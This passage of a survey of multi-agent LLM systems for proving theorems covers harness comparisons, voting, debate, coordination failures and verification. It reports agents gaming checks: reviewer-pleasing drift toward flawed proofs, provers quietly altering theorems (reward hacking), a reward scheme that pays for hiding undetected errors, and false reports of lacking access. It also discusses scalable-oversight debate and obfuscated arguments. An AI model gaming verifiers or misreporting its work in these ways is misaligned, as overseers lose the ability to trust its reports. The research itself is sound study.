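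Zheng and colleagues discuss three problems from another test, a private set of 100, that help to separate the possible causes of the system's success. In the first, about tilings, the system turned the question into a large logic puzzle and solved it with an existing program, while the single models attempted a purely theoretical solution. In the second, about representation theory, it looked up the exact statements of theorems that the other models could only approximate. Both successes came mainly from tools, and a single agent with the same tools might have managed them. The division of labour clearly mattered only in the third problem, from combinatorics, where one line of work developed the theory while another wrote code, and the reviewers found errors much like those the single models had made.

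The comparison between Danus and Rethlas controls for more, because both used the same worker and verifier models and started from the same prompt. Rethlas, which follows one line of reasoning at a time, ran three times without producing a proof that passed the verifier. It kept confusing related objects, such as versions with whole-number and fractional coefficients. Liu and colleagues attribute Danus's success to the way it organises the models. Its workers approached the problem from several directions, and each claim had to pass the verifier in the exact form that later proofs would use.

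That explanation is believable, although Danus also began by solving the fractional version of the problem. But Danus had more resources than Rethlas, with seven workers, a coordinator and occasional advice from GPT-5.5 Pro. A fairer comparison would be with seven copies of Rethlas that work for as long as Danus did, share nothing with each other and get the same advice. If all seven failed, that would be much stronger evidence that the fact graph helped. Liu and colleagues don't report such a run, and a single problem would be too few to settle the question anyway.

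One reported case shows how much a very small team can do. When asked through its web interface, GPT-5.5 Pro gave a completely wrong proof for a problem about algebraic groups. Rethlas solved the same problem with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, which are weaker at mathematics. This suggests that a prover with good tools and a separate verifier can make up for a weaker model, even without parallel workers.

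QED's results support a similar conclusion. An and colleagues gave each of the two probability problems to GPT-5.5 Pro five times, and all ten answers left out essential steps. QED solved one of the problems with GPT-5.5 Pro and the other with ordinary GPT-5.5, a weaker model than the one that had failed on its own. The comparison is weak, though, because each of the ten answers came from a single query, while QED can spend hundreds of dollars revising its work. QED's failure on both problems without a planner is more informative, because it suggests that extra attempts and a checker were not enough.

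Colosseum's advantage on TCS-Bench, the set of 300 research-level problems in theoretical computer science, depends heavily on the model it is compared with. Lin and colleagues used it to raise Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 30.3% to 54.0%. Gemini 3.1 Deep Think, which Google built for harder reasoning, scored 52.0% when called directly, so most of the gain was also available without Colosseum. Colosseum also does far more work than a single call. Its strategy stage alone involves 62 proposals and merged proposals per round, each with at least one critic, so the system makes more than 120 calls before it starts on the proof.

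The combined score of 71.0% is higher than GPT-5.6 Pro's 68.0% by nine problems out of 300. That gap may not reflect a real difference, because an automatic grader marked the proofs and its developers measured its accuracy at a little over 90%.

### Votes and debates

Voting is one of the simplest ways to use several agents. If each of eleven agents is right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 75% of the time. Shared errors shrink that gain. Voting also requires answers that a program can compare, such as the definite answers to FrontierMath problems. Two proofs of the same theorem are rarely identical, so agents can vote only on whether to accept a given proof.

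Colosseum reached 71.0% through such a vote among Gemini 3.7 Flash's eight critiques of each proof. The better of the two runs solved 165 problems, and the vote raised the total to 213. Together, the two runs solved 232 different problems, so the vote gained 48 of the 67 extra problems that a perfect choice would have added. The rest of Colosseum added 71 problems to Gemini 3.1 Pro's direct score, at a much higher cost. The same vote on proofs from two models called directly might do nearly as well, but Lin and colleagues do not report testing this.

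In a debate, the agents read one another's answers and arguments and can revise their own before the final decision. If two agents claim that n⁵ − n is always divisible by 60, for example, a third can point out that n = 2 gives 30, which the other two can quickly check. Debate should therefore help most when a decisive argument is hard to find but easy to check. However, a persuasive wrong argument can also spread to agents that had the right answer.

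Debate uses more computation than the number of agents suggests. Three agents that each answer once and then revise twice make nine calls, and the later calls are longer because they include the other agents' arguments. To compare the methods fairly, debate among three agents should be tested against a vote among nine or more independent answers, rather than three.

Comparisons at equal cost give little evidence that teams help. In their review of earlier research, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov note that single agents with the same tools and documents often match or beat teams at much lower cost. They also tested five ways of coordinating one model, Claude Opus 4.6, on 100 questions from a prediction market, where people bet on future events. They kept the tools, the prompt template and the length limit for each call the same. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, no two methods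 differed significantly. A sample of 100 would miss small differences, and predicting events differs from proving theorems, where a counterexample can end an argument. In the planning tests by Xu and colleagues, GPT-4.1 solved about as many mathematical olympiad problems alone as when it planned for a cheaper model.

There are still no equal-cost comparisons between teams and single agents on long proofs. Zhao and colleagues came closest when they tested RMA's memory, giving both versions the same budget. But both versions were teams, so the test shows the value of good records, not of having several agents. Comparing a team with a single agent in the same way would be expensive, mainly because experts would have to read all the proofs, but it wouldn't need new methods.

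Some systems try to get the benefit of disagreement without having agents talk to each other. Lin and colleagues describe one called Momus, which takes the main conjectures from a stalled proof attempt and asks fresh agents to prove each conjecture and also its negation. These agents don't see the reasoning that led to the conjecture, so they have less reason to defend it.

### When a newer model catches up

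The gain from a harness can also be short-lived. The AI co-mathematician's 48% on Tier 4 was a record when Zheng and colleagues reported it. By September 2026, according to the technology news site QbitAI, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version of Tier 4. The two scores are not strictly comparable because of the revision, but the gap is so large that this hardly matters. Within months, a newer model had brought a larger gain than the harness had given Gemini 3.1 Pro.

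Research groups have to decide whether to build a better harness or wait for a better model. Gusev and Bernal Neira had built tools for automated research before they tried a simple procedure with groups of ordinary coding agents. They told the agents to make progress in a given field, gave them access to papers and software, and had a fresh agent review every result. This worked where their earlier tools had not, but they used mostly the newest models available, which may explain much of the improvement.

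Teams can still be useful as models improve, because a team can use the better model too. OpenAI ran thousands of copies of a model well ahead of GPT-6 Astra on the Navier–Stokes problem, and switched to a further trained version during the run. It is therefore impossible to tell from this result how much the better model contributed and how much the size of the team did. In the only smaller run that OpenAI describes, nearly 100 agents solved a problem about the Euler equations that OpenAI had considered easier.

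## How coordination between agents fails

Some team failures are mistakes that an agent would also have made alone, such as the worker's conclusion, from n = 1, 3 and 5, that n⁵ − n is always divisible by 4. Another is a prover dropping its plan at the first hard step. Coordination fails when the team has the information it needs but loses it in the exchange between agents. Suppose a second worker has already computed 2⁵ − 2 = 30, which is a counterexample. If the team still reports divisibility by 4, the fault lies in how the two workers exchanged their results. A better model should make fewer mistakes of its own, but it won't necessarily coordinate better.

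### The first catalogue of failures

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, gave researchers their usual vocabulary for these failures. They collected 1,642 traces, or full records of what agents wrote and did, from seven open-source frameworks that worked on programming, mathematics and general tasks. Depending on the system, between 41% and 87% of the benchmark tasks ended in failure. Cemri and colleagues sorted what went wrong into 14 kinds of failure in three groups:

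- **System design.** The task or the roles are unclear, for example, or agents repeat steps they have already finished.
- **Misalignment between agents.** An agent ignores what another has told it, fails to ask for clarification or restarts the conversation.
- **Verification.** The run ends too early, or nobody checks the result properly.

Misalignment made up about a third of the failures. The boundaries between categories were never firm, and *Why Do Multiagent Systems Fail?*, an earlier version of the work, sorted failures into 18 kinds in four groups. The models were of GPT-4's generation, so the rates are out of date, but later researchers still use the categories.

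The mathematics traces were a poor source of evidence on coordination. Ishfaq and Melo (2026), in *ToMAS*, started from 423 traces labelled as misalignment and set aside 258, all from school word problems and olympiad questions. In these traces one agent solved the problem and its partner only ran code, so the partner had no beliefs or intentions that the solver could misunderstand. Ishfaq and Melo confirmed this in all eight traces they sampled. They also examined 242 misalignment traces from other kinds of task, and only 39 clearly showed an agent acting on a wrong idea of what another agent knew or needed. In one, a coder put hours and minutes into a field that accepts only a whole hour, and the tester tested the schedule without checking the format.

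A behaviour labelled in a failed run may not have caused the failure. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the 14 categories to successful runs as well. With Gemini 3 Flash, agents repeated steps in 71% of failed runs and 59% of successful ones, so repetition may be a normal part of exploring a problem. Faulty verification distinguished the two groups much better, occurring in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones.

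Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, found that the three groups overlap with categories from other research, and took this as support for their own classification of agent failures. But they built that classification partly from the 14 categories, so some overlap was inevitable.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov make the more practical complaint that nobody can use the catalogue to predict a system's failures from its design. It helps to order failures by when they happen: when agents hand over a task, share what they know, react to one another's answers or decide to stop.

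### Handing over the task

A task can change when one agent passes it to another. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) studied more than 2,500 runs with recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent worked for a different person or organisation and had private documents. When agents delegated part of a job, they sometimes dropped, narrowed or widened a condition, such as a price limit.

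In a proof, the condition might be an assumption. If the theorem needs a claim for every whole number n but the coordinator asks a worker only about odd n, the worker can return a correct proof of the wrong claim. The obvious protection is to write out each claim exactly, as QED requires its planner to do. An and colleagues' tests of planning don't show how much this helps on its own.

Even an accurate handover can also leave a gap, because each agent looks after its own part and nobody looks after the whole. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. The classic example is bystanders who all assume that someone else will help. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested whether it happens to language models. They asked either a single Claude agent or a team of nine, with one manager and eight coders, to write a program that decides which hospital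 patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of the sepsis cases and keep the average cost to at most $1,000 per patient, but it could not do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to catch at least 27 of them. Treating 27 patients at $4,000 each already costs an average of $1,080 across all 100. The agents therefore had to decide which goal to sacrifice, and the researchers used the single agent's choice as the standard.

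With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent did. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and only one to five points with two less capable models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gap was smallest with Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and ranged from 12 to 17 points with the other models. A good result on one task is therefore weak evidence of how a team of the same model will behave on another.

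To find the cause, Srinivasan and colleagues had a model read the transcripts of the sepsis runs and record whether any agent had run the finished program on real data, noticed that the program missed patients, and tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, all three behaviours were less common in the teams than in the single-agent runs, even though each team had nine agents who could have done them. Across all models, the average gap was 24 points, and it shrank to 4 once the researchers controlled for these behaviours, which therefore statistically account for 84% of the gap. The explanation worked less well for the news task, where the link was consistent only for Opus 4.7.

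The researchers then tried several changes to the team. The table shows the average effect on the share of sepsis cases caught, compared with the ordinary team.

| Change | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A group chat for all nine agents | 12.5 (not statistically significant) |
| A safety document that the manager writes before dividing the work | 15.2 |
| One coder with responsibility for the safety of the whole program | 26.4 |
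| Both the document and the responsible coder | 31.8 |
| A single agent instead of a team | 24.1 |

Reviews did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems in the whole system. Besides having a warning, the responsible coder could change any file, whoever had written it. The document, by contrast, probably made agents more cautious in their own modules, but it did not make them test more.

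When a team of agents writes a proof, the step they are most likely to leave unchecked is the one that combines their results. The workers who proved divisibility by 6 and by 10 have finished their assignments, and neither has a reason to test the claim of divisibility by 60 at n = 2. Colosseum assigns this check to its global verifier. The sepsis results suggest that such an agent should also be able to change any part of the proof, but this is an extrapolation, because the agents in those tests were choosing between two goals and a proof involves no such choice.

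### Sharing information

Each agent has its own context, so a fact that one of them knows reaches the others only through a message or a shared file. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, measured how much gets lost on the way. They wrote 32 kinds of puzzle, such as finding a route or satisfying a set of constraints, that a model can usually solve alone. They then split each puzzle between two copies of the same model, which could exchange messages but could not see each other's half. The "tax" is the difference between the two scores:

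tax = score of one agent with the whole puzzle − score of two agents with half each

Since the puzzles are easy for one agent, most of this difference should come from the exchange between agents. Success rates fell by roughly half for the weakest of the 11 models and fell somewhat for the strongest. The losses were largest on spatial puzzles, where one misunderstood step ruins the rest of a route.

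Sun and colleagues traced the losses to four stages of the conversation. The same two workers can illustrate them:

1. **Grounding.** An agent states something that neither of them was given. One worker might write that they already know n⁵ − n to be divisible by 4.
2. **Querying.** Neither agent asks for what it lacks. The first worker never asks which small cases the second has computed.
3. **Integration.** Nobody writes down both sets of facts together before drawing a conclusion. Writing 6 = 2 × 3 next to 10 = 2 × 5 would have exposed the shared factor.
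4. **Re-derivation.** The agent that receives the answer accepts it without working it out again. Trying n = 2 would have been enough.

To reduce the loss, the researchers added four clauses to the agents' instructions, one for each stage. This recovered about 38% of it, with a margin of error of 14 points either way. When they left out one clause at a time, the recovery fell to 10% without the clause about re-derivation and barely changed without the one about integration. The best single instruction to add is probably to recompute a partner's answer before accepting it, but the margins of error are wide and the most important clause varied with the type of puzzle.

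They also paired strong models with a weak one, GPT-4.1-nano. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.87 on average, two copies of the weak model 0.35, and a mixed pair 0.73. This is encouraging for systems that use cheap workers alongside a better model, but the researchers tried only three such combinations. All the experiments used two agents and artificial puzzles. The loss shrank as models improved, so it may be smaller with the newest ones, although such trends can reverse, as the sepsis task showed.

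Recent models still accept one another's factual claims without checking them. In all their runs, Shekkizhar and colleagues found no agent that went back to a source unprompted to check another agent's factual claim, though some agents did repeat calculations. One agent reported that it had no web access because its browser was switched off, although it could have fetched pages with a script. When an agent wrongly reported that it had no access, the others tended to believe it and stop trying.

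Many agents did not ask other agents for documents. They could look up which agents were available, but mostly contacted them only if the task named the documents those agents held. Some final reports listed a document as "not provided" when an agent that nobody had contacted had it.

Danus guards against false claims by letting workers build only on facts that the verifier has accepted. It has no such check for negative reports. The global memory can list a route as a dead end without proof, and a worker who believes the entry may never try the route. Colosseum requires the exact step at which an attempt failed to be recorded in its shared directory, which at least gives the next agent something to test.

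### Reacting to one another's answers

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of how agents respond to each other. The researchers ran 7,300 tasks as debates. The group's answer was wrong in 3,543 of them, and the researchers analysed the 3,211 of those that went beyond one round.

The tasks included short programs and questions about medicine, finance, ethics and general knowledge, but none asked for a proof. The models were small or mid-sized, with 3 billion to about 120 billion parameters.

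Pitre and colleagues found failed recovery, where agents do not correct an earlier mistake, in 94.9% of the failed discussions, and faulty consensus in 83.4%. The first figure is not very surprising, because a discussion that ends with a wrong answer has almost by definition failed to recover from something. Their comparison with 500 discussions that ended correctly is more informative, though its figures differ slightly from those above because it leaves out the programming tasks.

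| Type of error | Discussions that ended right | Discussions that ended wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Use of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Consensus | 51% | 93% |
| Recovery | 37% | 94% |
| Coordination | 14% | 53% |
| Keeping a wrong view of the question | 8% | 60% |

Reasoning errors were equally common in both groups, but in the successful discussions the agents corrected them. Some of this contrast may come from the labelling, because the model that labelled the successful discussions did not know how they had ended, while the labels for the others came from a procedure that looked for failures. The labelling would not explain why the two groups are level in the first two rows.

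In the first round, agents answer alone and make their own mistakes. The pattern of errors changes in the second round, once they have read each other's answers. Reasoning errors become less common, but more groups settle on something wrong, and later rounds often fail to correct it. Early agreement also seems to make agents less attentive. After agreeing early, they were 2.8 times as likely to ignore the result of a tool, such as a calculation.

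Groups of seven agents made fewer reasoning errors than groups of three, but they did not fail significantly less often, and they more often overruled a minority that had the right answer. Giving agents explicit roles had no detectable effect. A hierarchy made groups switch answers less often but did not make them more accurate.

Access to documents helped far more than any of these changes. On questions that require combining facts from several sources, a search tool cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. In mathematics, a numerical test or a computer search for counterexamples could help in the same way, because it gives agents evidence other than one another's opinions.

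#### When the minority is right

In 13.5% of the discussions, at least one agent in the minority started with the right answer, but the group ended with a wrong one. In another 5.8%, such an agent persuaded the group. Correct minorities therefore failed to persuade the group about 70% of the time.

Discussion still helped overall, since the first majority was right in 38.7% of the cases and the final answer in 55.8%. On medical questions, where the discussions relied more on evidence, the share of right answers rose from 7% to 63%. On ethical questions it fell from 70.5% to 61.5%, and correct minorities lost about 15 times as often as they won. Mathematics should be closer to the medical case when the objection is a counterexample that anyone can check, but it may be closer to the ethical case when the objection is that a step "needs more justification".

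Agents became more confident even when they were wrong, so giving more weight to confident agents would not be a good solution. Pitre and colleagues instead trained a program to predict, one round ahead, when a group would agree too early. Its predictions were right for 66% of the discussions, compared with 56% for a program that never gives a warning. The researchers measured only the accuracy of the predictions, not whether acting on them led to better answers.

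In a system that merges many candidate proofs, a correct objection can disappear without any agent arguing against it. In the earlier example, a critic attached the counterexample n = 2 to one of the candidates claiming divisibility by 60. A merging agent that treats this objection as one opinion among several may leave it out when writing a clean new version of the argument. Agents at the next level see only the new version.

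Colosseum's benchmark runs merge 32 candidates into one in four steps. If each merging agent keeps a valid objection 90% of the time and the objection follows a single path, it survives all four steps with probability 0.9⁴, or about 66%. The groups of candidates overlap, which improves the odds because several agents may read the same objection, but a single agent writes the final version and can still drop it.

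To prevent this loss, Colosseum requires mergers to answer every serious objection or pass it on. Lin and colleagues did not measure the rule's effect separately. The global verifier could still find the counterexample, but it would have to rediscover it independently.

An objection may have no effect even when it reaches the right agent. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) examines agents that can consult a stronger model. On programming tasks, when the agent did not choose when to get advice, many of the failures involved ignored advice. This was much less common on a second benchmark. Advice may work better when an agent has asked for it, which is one argument for letting a stuck worker request help rather than sending it comments on a schedule.

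### Deciding when to stop

Shekkizhar and colleagues found that the coordinator often submitted its result while it was still waiting for replies, and did so more often in larger teams. The messaging systems don't show whether an agent is still working or stuck, so a coordinator may wait forever for a stuck agent or submit its result without a lemma the proof needs.

Other teams never finish. Zheng and colleagues describe a cycle in the AI co-mathematician in which a reviewer keeps rejecting a proof, the author keeps revising it, and the two never agree. The reasoning often gets worse as the cycle continues, with more and more invented steps, which people call a "death spiral". The agents that Shekkizhar and colleagues studied got stuck in a similar way when they kept asking one another for information that nobody had, and some of those teams never submitted anything.

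A review may not end because the proof has a gap that no agent can fill, in which case the reviewer is right to keep rejecting it, or because the proof is correct and the reviewer is too strict. Even people reading the full record can find it hard to tell a stalled run from a slow one. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three people independently sorted 536 failures of multi-agent systems into four overlapping categories. All three chose the same combination of categories in only 52% of cases, and they agreed least about whether a run was repeating itself or had stalled.

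By a rough calculation, a report that still fails after five rounds of review probably has a real problem. In the earlier example, three independent reviewers all approve a correct report 51% of the time. If the rounds are independent too, a correct report would pass within five rounds about 97% of the time. Actual reviewers are less independent. Those in the AI co-mathematician remember earlier rounds, and a reviewer with a mistaken objection may repeat it.

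More rounds of review also give a flawed proof more chances to be accepted. If it has a 5% chance of passing review in each round, it has a 40% chance of passing within ten rounds. A long review can therefore end with the author and reviewers agreeing on a flawed proof.

Zheng and colleagues have added several mechanisms against endless review cycles, including the option to pass a dispute to the project coordinator. They do not report how often the cycles occur or how much the mechanisms reduce them, and they acknowledge that models still frequently disagree. Early users learned to recognise a workstream stuck in such a cycle and to trust its output less.

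That is not possible when the system runs without a user, as it did on benchmarks. On hard problems it sometimes kept working for more than a day because it could not produce a clean solution. The developers therefore set a time limit, 24 hours for their own tests and 48 for FrontierMath, after which the coordinator had to give an answer. Aletheia and QED limit the number of attempts instead. Any such limit ends the cycle but can also cut off a proof that needed one more revision. Aletheia can return no solution, which is safer than forcing the coordinator to answer while its reviewers still object.

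## How a flawed argument can pass its checkers

Most of these systems stop when a verifier approves the proof, so a model that keeps revising its proof is searching for a version the verifier will approve. That version could be a correct proof or one with an error the verifier cannot detect, and on a hard problem the flawed proof may be much easier to find.

Suppose a worker has to prove the false claim that n⁵ − n is always divisible by 60. Its first draft combines divisibility by 6 and by 10. The verifier rejects this because 6 and 10 share a factor, so the worker switches to 4 and 15 and now needs divisibility by 4. The verifier flags that step as lacking detail. The next draft proves the case of odd n in full, using the fact that n − 1 and n + 1 are both even, and wrongly adds that even n is similar. For n = 2, n⁵ − n is 30, which is not divisible by 4. Each revision responds to a fair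 objection and makes the draft look more careful, but the error remains and is now in a step the verifier may not check.

A flawed argument can pass its checkers without any intention to deceive. Revision removes the errors the verifier can detect, so the errors that survive many rounds are mostly ones it can't.

Zheng and colleagues observed what they call reviewer-pleasing bias in the AI co-mathematician. Every reviewer had to approve the document, so when an agent could not repair an argument, it sometimes moved towards a version that was still wrong but whose errors the reviewers no longer noticed. People can also find such arguments hard to untangle. Zheng and colleagues describe the behaviour as "relatively rare" but give no figure. A reliable figure would be hard to get, because only errors that somebody later found can be counted.

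Dang, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the Cognitive Well*, describe the same trap in systems for olympiad problems. In this "cognitive well", repeated revision settles on a wrong solution that the verifier rates as basically correct, treating the fatal flaw as a minor slip. They think this happens partly because designers use the verifier's score to measure progress. A verifier that cannot solve the problem itself may detect a gap but cannot determine whether it can be filled with one more line or cannot be filled at all.

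How often a verifier approves a flawed solution seems to depend heavily on its instructions. Dang and colleagues cite an earlier test of Yichen Huang and Lin Yang's pipeline. On 28 of 30 problems, the pipeline returned a solution that its own verifier had given five perfect scores, but most of those solutions were completely wrong. When Dang and colleagues ran the pipeline themselves, it returned 15 approved solutions. An automatic grader with reference solutions rejected only one of them, though this grader also misses some errors.

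In the rejected solution, the author proved two partial results and admitted that it could not prove the final step. The verifier accepted this text in six of 20 further checks, but never accepted it once the researchers deleted the admission. Apparently the admission led the verifier to check only whether the partial results were true, and not whether the text solved the original problem.

At that rate, the chance of five approvals in a row is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. But the pipeline can make up to 100 runs on a problem, and if each run submitted such a text once, the chance that at least one would pass is about 22%.

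### Proving a different theorem

A prover can also win approval by changing the problem, as An and colleagues noticed while developing QED. They consider this a form of reward hacking, in which a model passes a test without doing the intended task.

A prover might swap two quantifiers and prove a trivial statement that uses almost the same words as the original. Suppose the task is to prove that there is a number larger than 1 that divides n⁵ − n for every n. The same number has to work for all n, and 30 does. If the prover swaps "there is" and "for every", it proves instead that for every n there is a number larger than 1 that divides n⁵ − n. This is trivial because the number can now change with n, so when n is at least 2 it can be n⁵ − n itself.

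An added assumption can even make a false claim true. The number n⁵ − n is not always divisible by 60, but it is when n is odd, so a prover that adds "let n be odd" to the statement can write a correct proof. The restriction is harder to spot when the prover copies the theorem exactly but writes "we may assume that n is odd" in the middle of the argument and never proves the even case.

QED's word-by-word comparison should easily catch the swapped quantifiers and the added assumption if the prover states its altered theorem openly. In the special-case example, the stated theorem matches the problem, so the verifier has to work out from the argument what the proof covers, as QED's instructions ask. An and colleagues don't report how often provers altered a statement, and they didn't test QED without this check, so its effect is unknown.

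The comparison also can't help when the original wording is ambiguous, as it was when Aletheia gave empty answers to Erdős's questions and when Danus first built the version with fractions.

### Training the verifier

Instructions don't change a model's abilities. Researchers have also tried training provers and verifiers together, rewarding the prover when the verifier approves its work and the verifier when its verdict is right. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied primary-school mathematics and found a tension between how well a model performs and how easily others can follow its solutions. They proposed a way to balance the two.

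In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) applied this kind of training to olympiad proofs. Experts scored sample proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (sound overall, with minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fatally flawed), and the verifier earned more reward the closer its score came to theirs. The researchers noticed that a verifier could receive the full reward for scoring a flawed proof correctly even if it had made up the flaws it reported.

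They therefore trained a meta-verifier, which judges whether the flaws listed in the verifier's report exist and justify the score. Once this judgement counted towards the reward, the average quality of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, though the meta-verifier itself gave those marks, so they may be generous. The training seems to have made the verifier's objections more often correct, which helps an author who has to act on them, but the accuracy of its scores did not change.

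A meta-verifier examines only the flaws that a verifier reports, so it can expose an invented flaw but can't find a missed one. To catch missed flaws, Shao and colleagues have the system check each new proof many times. If no check produces a flaw that the meta-verifier confirms, the system labels the proof correct and uses it to train the next verifier. This procedure entirely replaced the human experts in the last two rounds of training, and Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with expert judgement. But if all the checks miss the same kind of error, the next verifier will learn to accept it.

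The prover's reward has a similar weakness. Shao and colleagues required the prover to assess each of its own proofs so that it would report its mistakes. The verifier's score for the proof counts for 0.76 of the reward. The other 0.24 depends on whether the prover's score matches the verifier's and whether the meta-verifier accepts the prover's assessment. The table shows the reward the formula gives when the meta-verifier accepts the assessment.

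| Proof | Prover's own assessment | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, and the verifier agrees | Correct | 1.00 |
| Fatal error that the verifier finds | Admits the error | 0.24 |
| Fatal error that the verifier finds | Claims the proof is correct | 0 |
| Fatal error that the verifier misses | Claims the proof is correct | 1.00 |
| Fatal error that the verifier misses | Admits the error | 0.76 |

Reporting an error in its own proof raises the prover's reward if the verifier also finds the error. If the verifier misses it, the prover gets a higher reward for not reporting it, equal to the reward for a correct proof.

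For the hardest competition problems, the system kept 64 candidate proofs, checked each 64 times, and continued for up to 16 rounds or until a proof passed all 64 checks. Experts graded the best proofs, and the model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. The problems it fully solved had passed all 64 checks, and on the others it usually identified the real gaps in its own proofs. Very heavy checking may therefore keep a system out of the trap, at least on problems of this length. But it is expensive: Dang and colleagues estimate that the procedure allows for more than $3,000 of computation per problem. Repeated checking also helped much less on the harder proofs that Kong and colleagues collected.

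### Taking a doubtful claim out of its proof

Dang and colleagues designed Momus to escape the trap more cheaply. It works in these steps:

1. Four provers each write a solution, and a strict verifier returns a short list of specific mistakes. Momus accepts a solution only if it gets a perfect score in three independent checks.
2. If no solution passes, a model picks up to three claims on which the best attempts depend. It writes each one as a separate problem, together with its negation.
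3. Fresh provers, without the stalled proof in their contexts, try to prove the claim, while others try to prove the negation.
4. If exactly one side succeeds, Momus stores the result and gives it to the next round of provers. One prover in each round gets none of this material, so that it can start from a new idea.

In the example about 60, the doubtful claim is that n⁵ − n is divisible by 4 for every even n. This claim takes up half a sentence in the long proof. When it is stated separately, provers can work on either the claim or its negation, which is that some even n gives a number not divisible by 4. To prove the negation, a prover only has to try n = 2. That proof shows that the next provers should give up the approach, which a failed attempt to prove the claim would not have shown.

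Trying to prove both a claim and its negation also checks the verifier. If a lenient verifier approves both proofs, at least one must be wrong, so Momus treats the claim as unsettled. But if the verifier approves only the proof of the false statement, that statement enters the memory.

With Gemini 3.1 Pro, Momus scored 87.6% on a set of 30 olympiad-level problems, at about $9 per problem. With the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, the full system scored 55%, but only 34.3% without the step that extracts claims, even though the reduced version could spend as much on every problem as the full one had spent on its hardest. On one problem, the reduced version's verifier gave a completely wrong solution six points out of seven, and the reduced version never moved on from that solution. The full system settled several claims on the same problem and then solved it.

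It is less clear that the benefit comes from removing the old proof from the context. Dang and colleagues tested this on 73 extracted claims. Their provers settled 30 of them in isolation and 25 when the researchers attached the original problem and two earlier attempts. The researchers point out that 20 of the 30 failed with the extra material, but this means that 15 other claims succeeded only with it. A split of 20 to 15 could easily be chance. The longer prompts might also have made the task harder, whatever they contained. Momus may benefit more from stating the gap exactly and trying its negation than from hiding the old attempt.

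When the researchers showed their verifier three earlier attempts at the same problem, its marks matched human marks in 49.8% of cases, up from 28.1%. But it also accepted more flawed solutions, 26.9% instead of 17.2%, and Momus seemed to do worse with this version. This makes sense, because the search continues for another round after a wrong rejection but ends after a wrong acceptance. So a benchmark that rewards agreement with human graders can favour the wrong verifier for this kind of loop.

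### Trusting a whole because of its parts

Momus isolates a few claims that look doubtful. A more ambitious approach breaks up an entire argument until every piece is small enough to judge. This idea comes from AI safety research on how people can supervise systems whose work they can't follow as a whole. Factored cognition is the hypothesis that people can solve hard problems by splitting them into small questions, each of which somebody can answer without seeing the rest.

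In 2018 Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei proposed a training method called iterated amplification. A person answers a hard question with the help of several copies of a model, each of which answers a smaller question. The model then learns to give the combined answer directly, and the person can use the improved model on harder questions. If every small answer is right and the answers fit together properly, the combined answer is right too, even if nobody could have judged it as a whole. Danus's fact graph relies on the same reasoning.

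Checking every piece of a huge argument takes a lot of work. Debate, which Geoffrey Irving proposed with Christiano and Amodei in 2018, was meant to avoid this. In its recursive form, one model defends an answer by splitting it into subclaims, and an opponent picks one to challenge. The defender then splits that subclaim, and the process repeats until they reach a claim that a person can judge directly. The person judges only that claim, so the method works only if the opponent can trace the flaw through every split.

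### Flaws that neither side can find

A debater with a wrong answer can split the argument so that neither side knows which part is false. This is the obfuscated arguments problem, which Barnes and Christiano described in 2020. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with prime numbers.

Suppose a debater claims that 8,051 is prime because it has no divisor from 2 to 30, none from 31 to 60 and none from 61 to 89. These ranges are enough because any number that isn't prime has a divisor between 2 and its square root, which here is just under 90. The third claim is false, since 8,051 = 83 × 97, and with a number this small anyone can find the error. If the debater makes the same kind of argument about a suitable 600-digit number, a quick test can show that the number isn't prime, but no known method can find its factors in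 a reasonable time. Both debaters then know that one of the claims is false, but the honest one cannot tell the judge which one.

Checking steps at random is a poor way to find a single flaw in a long argument. If one of 1,000 steps is wrong, checking 20 random steps finds it with a probability of 2%, and the judge has to check 950 to raise that to 95%. Random checks work much better on arguments that fail only when many steps are wrong. If 50 of the 1,000 steps were wrong, 20 checks would find at least one of them almost two thirds of the time.

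Barnes and Christiano encountered this problem in debates between people about physics questions. The honest debater could reply to a long, flawed argument that it must contain an error somewhere, but a dishonest debater can say the same about a long, correct one. In both cases, nearly every step the judge examines is right.

### An opponent that only has to be unsure

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a form of debate in which the opponent never has to find the flaw. A prover defends an answer, and an estimator states how likely each claim is. The debate runs as follows:

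1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the true answer is yes.
2. The prover splits the claim into a few subclaims. The estimator gives probabilities for them, including how likely they are to be true together.
3. The prover chooses one subclaim to continue with, and states whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. It splits that subclaim, and the next round begins.
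4. After a fixed number of rounds, a person judges the last small claim directly.

The prover earns a reward when it correctly predicts whether one of the estimator's probabilities is too high or too low, and the estimator loses the same amount. An error shows up when the estimates for the subclaims are inconsistent with the earlier estimate for the claim they support, or when the person's judgement differs from the last estimate.

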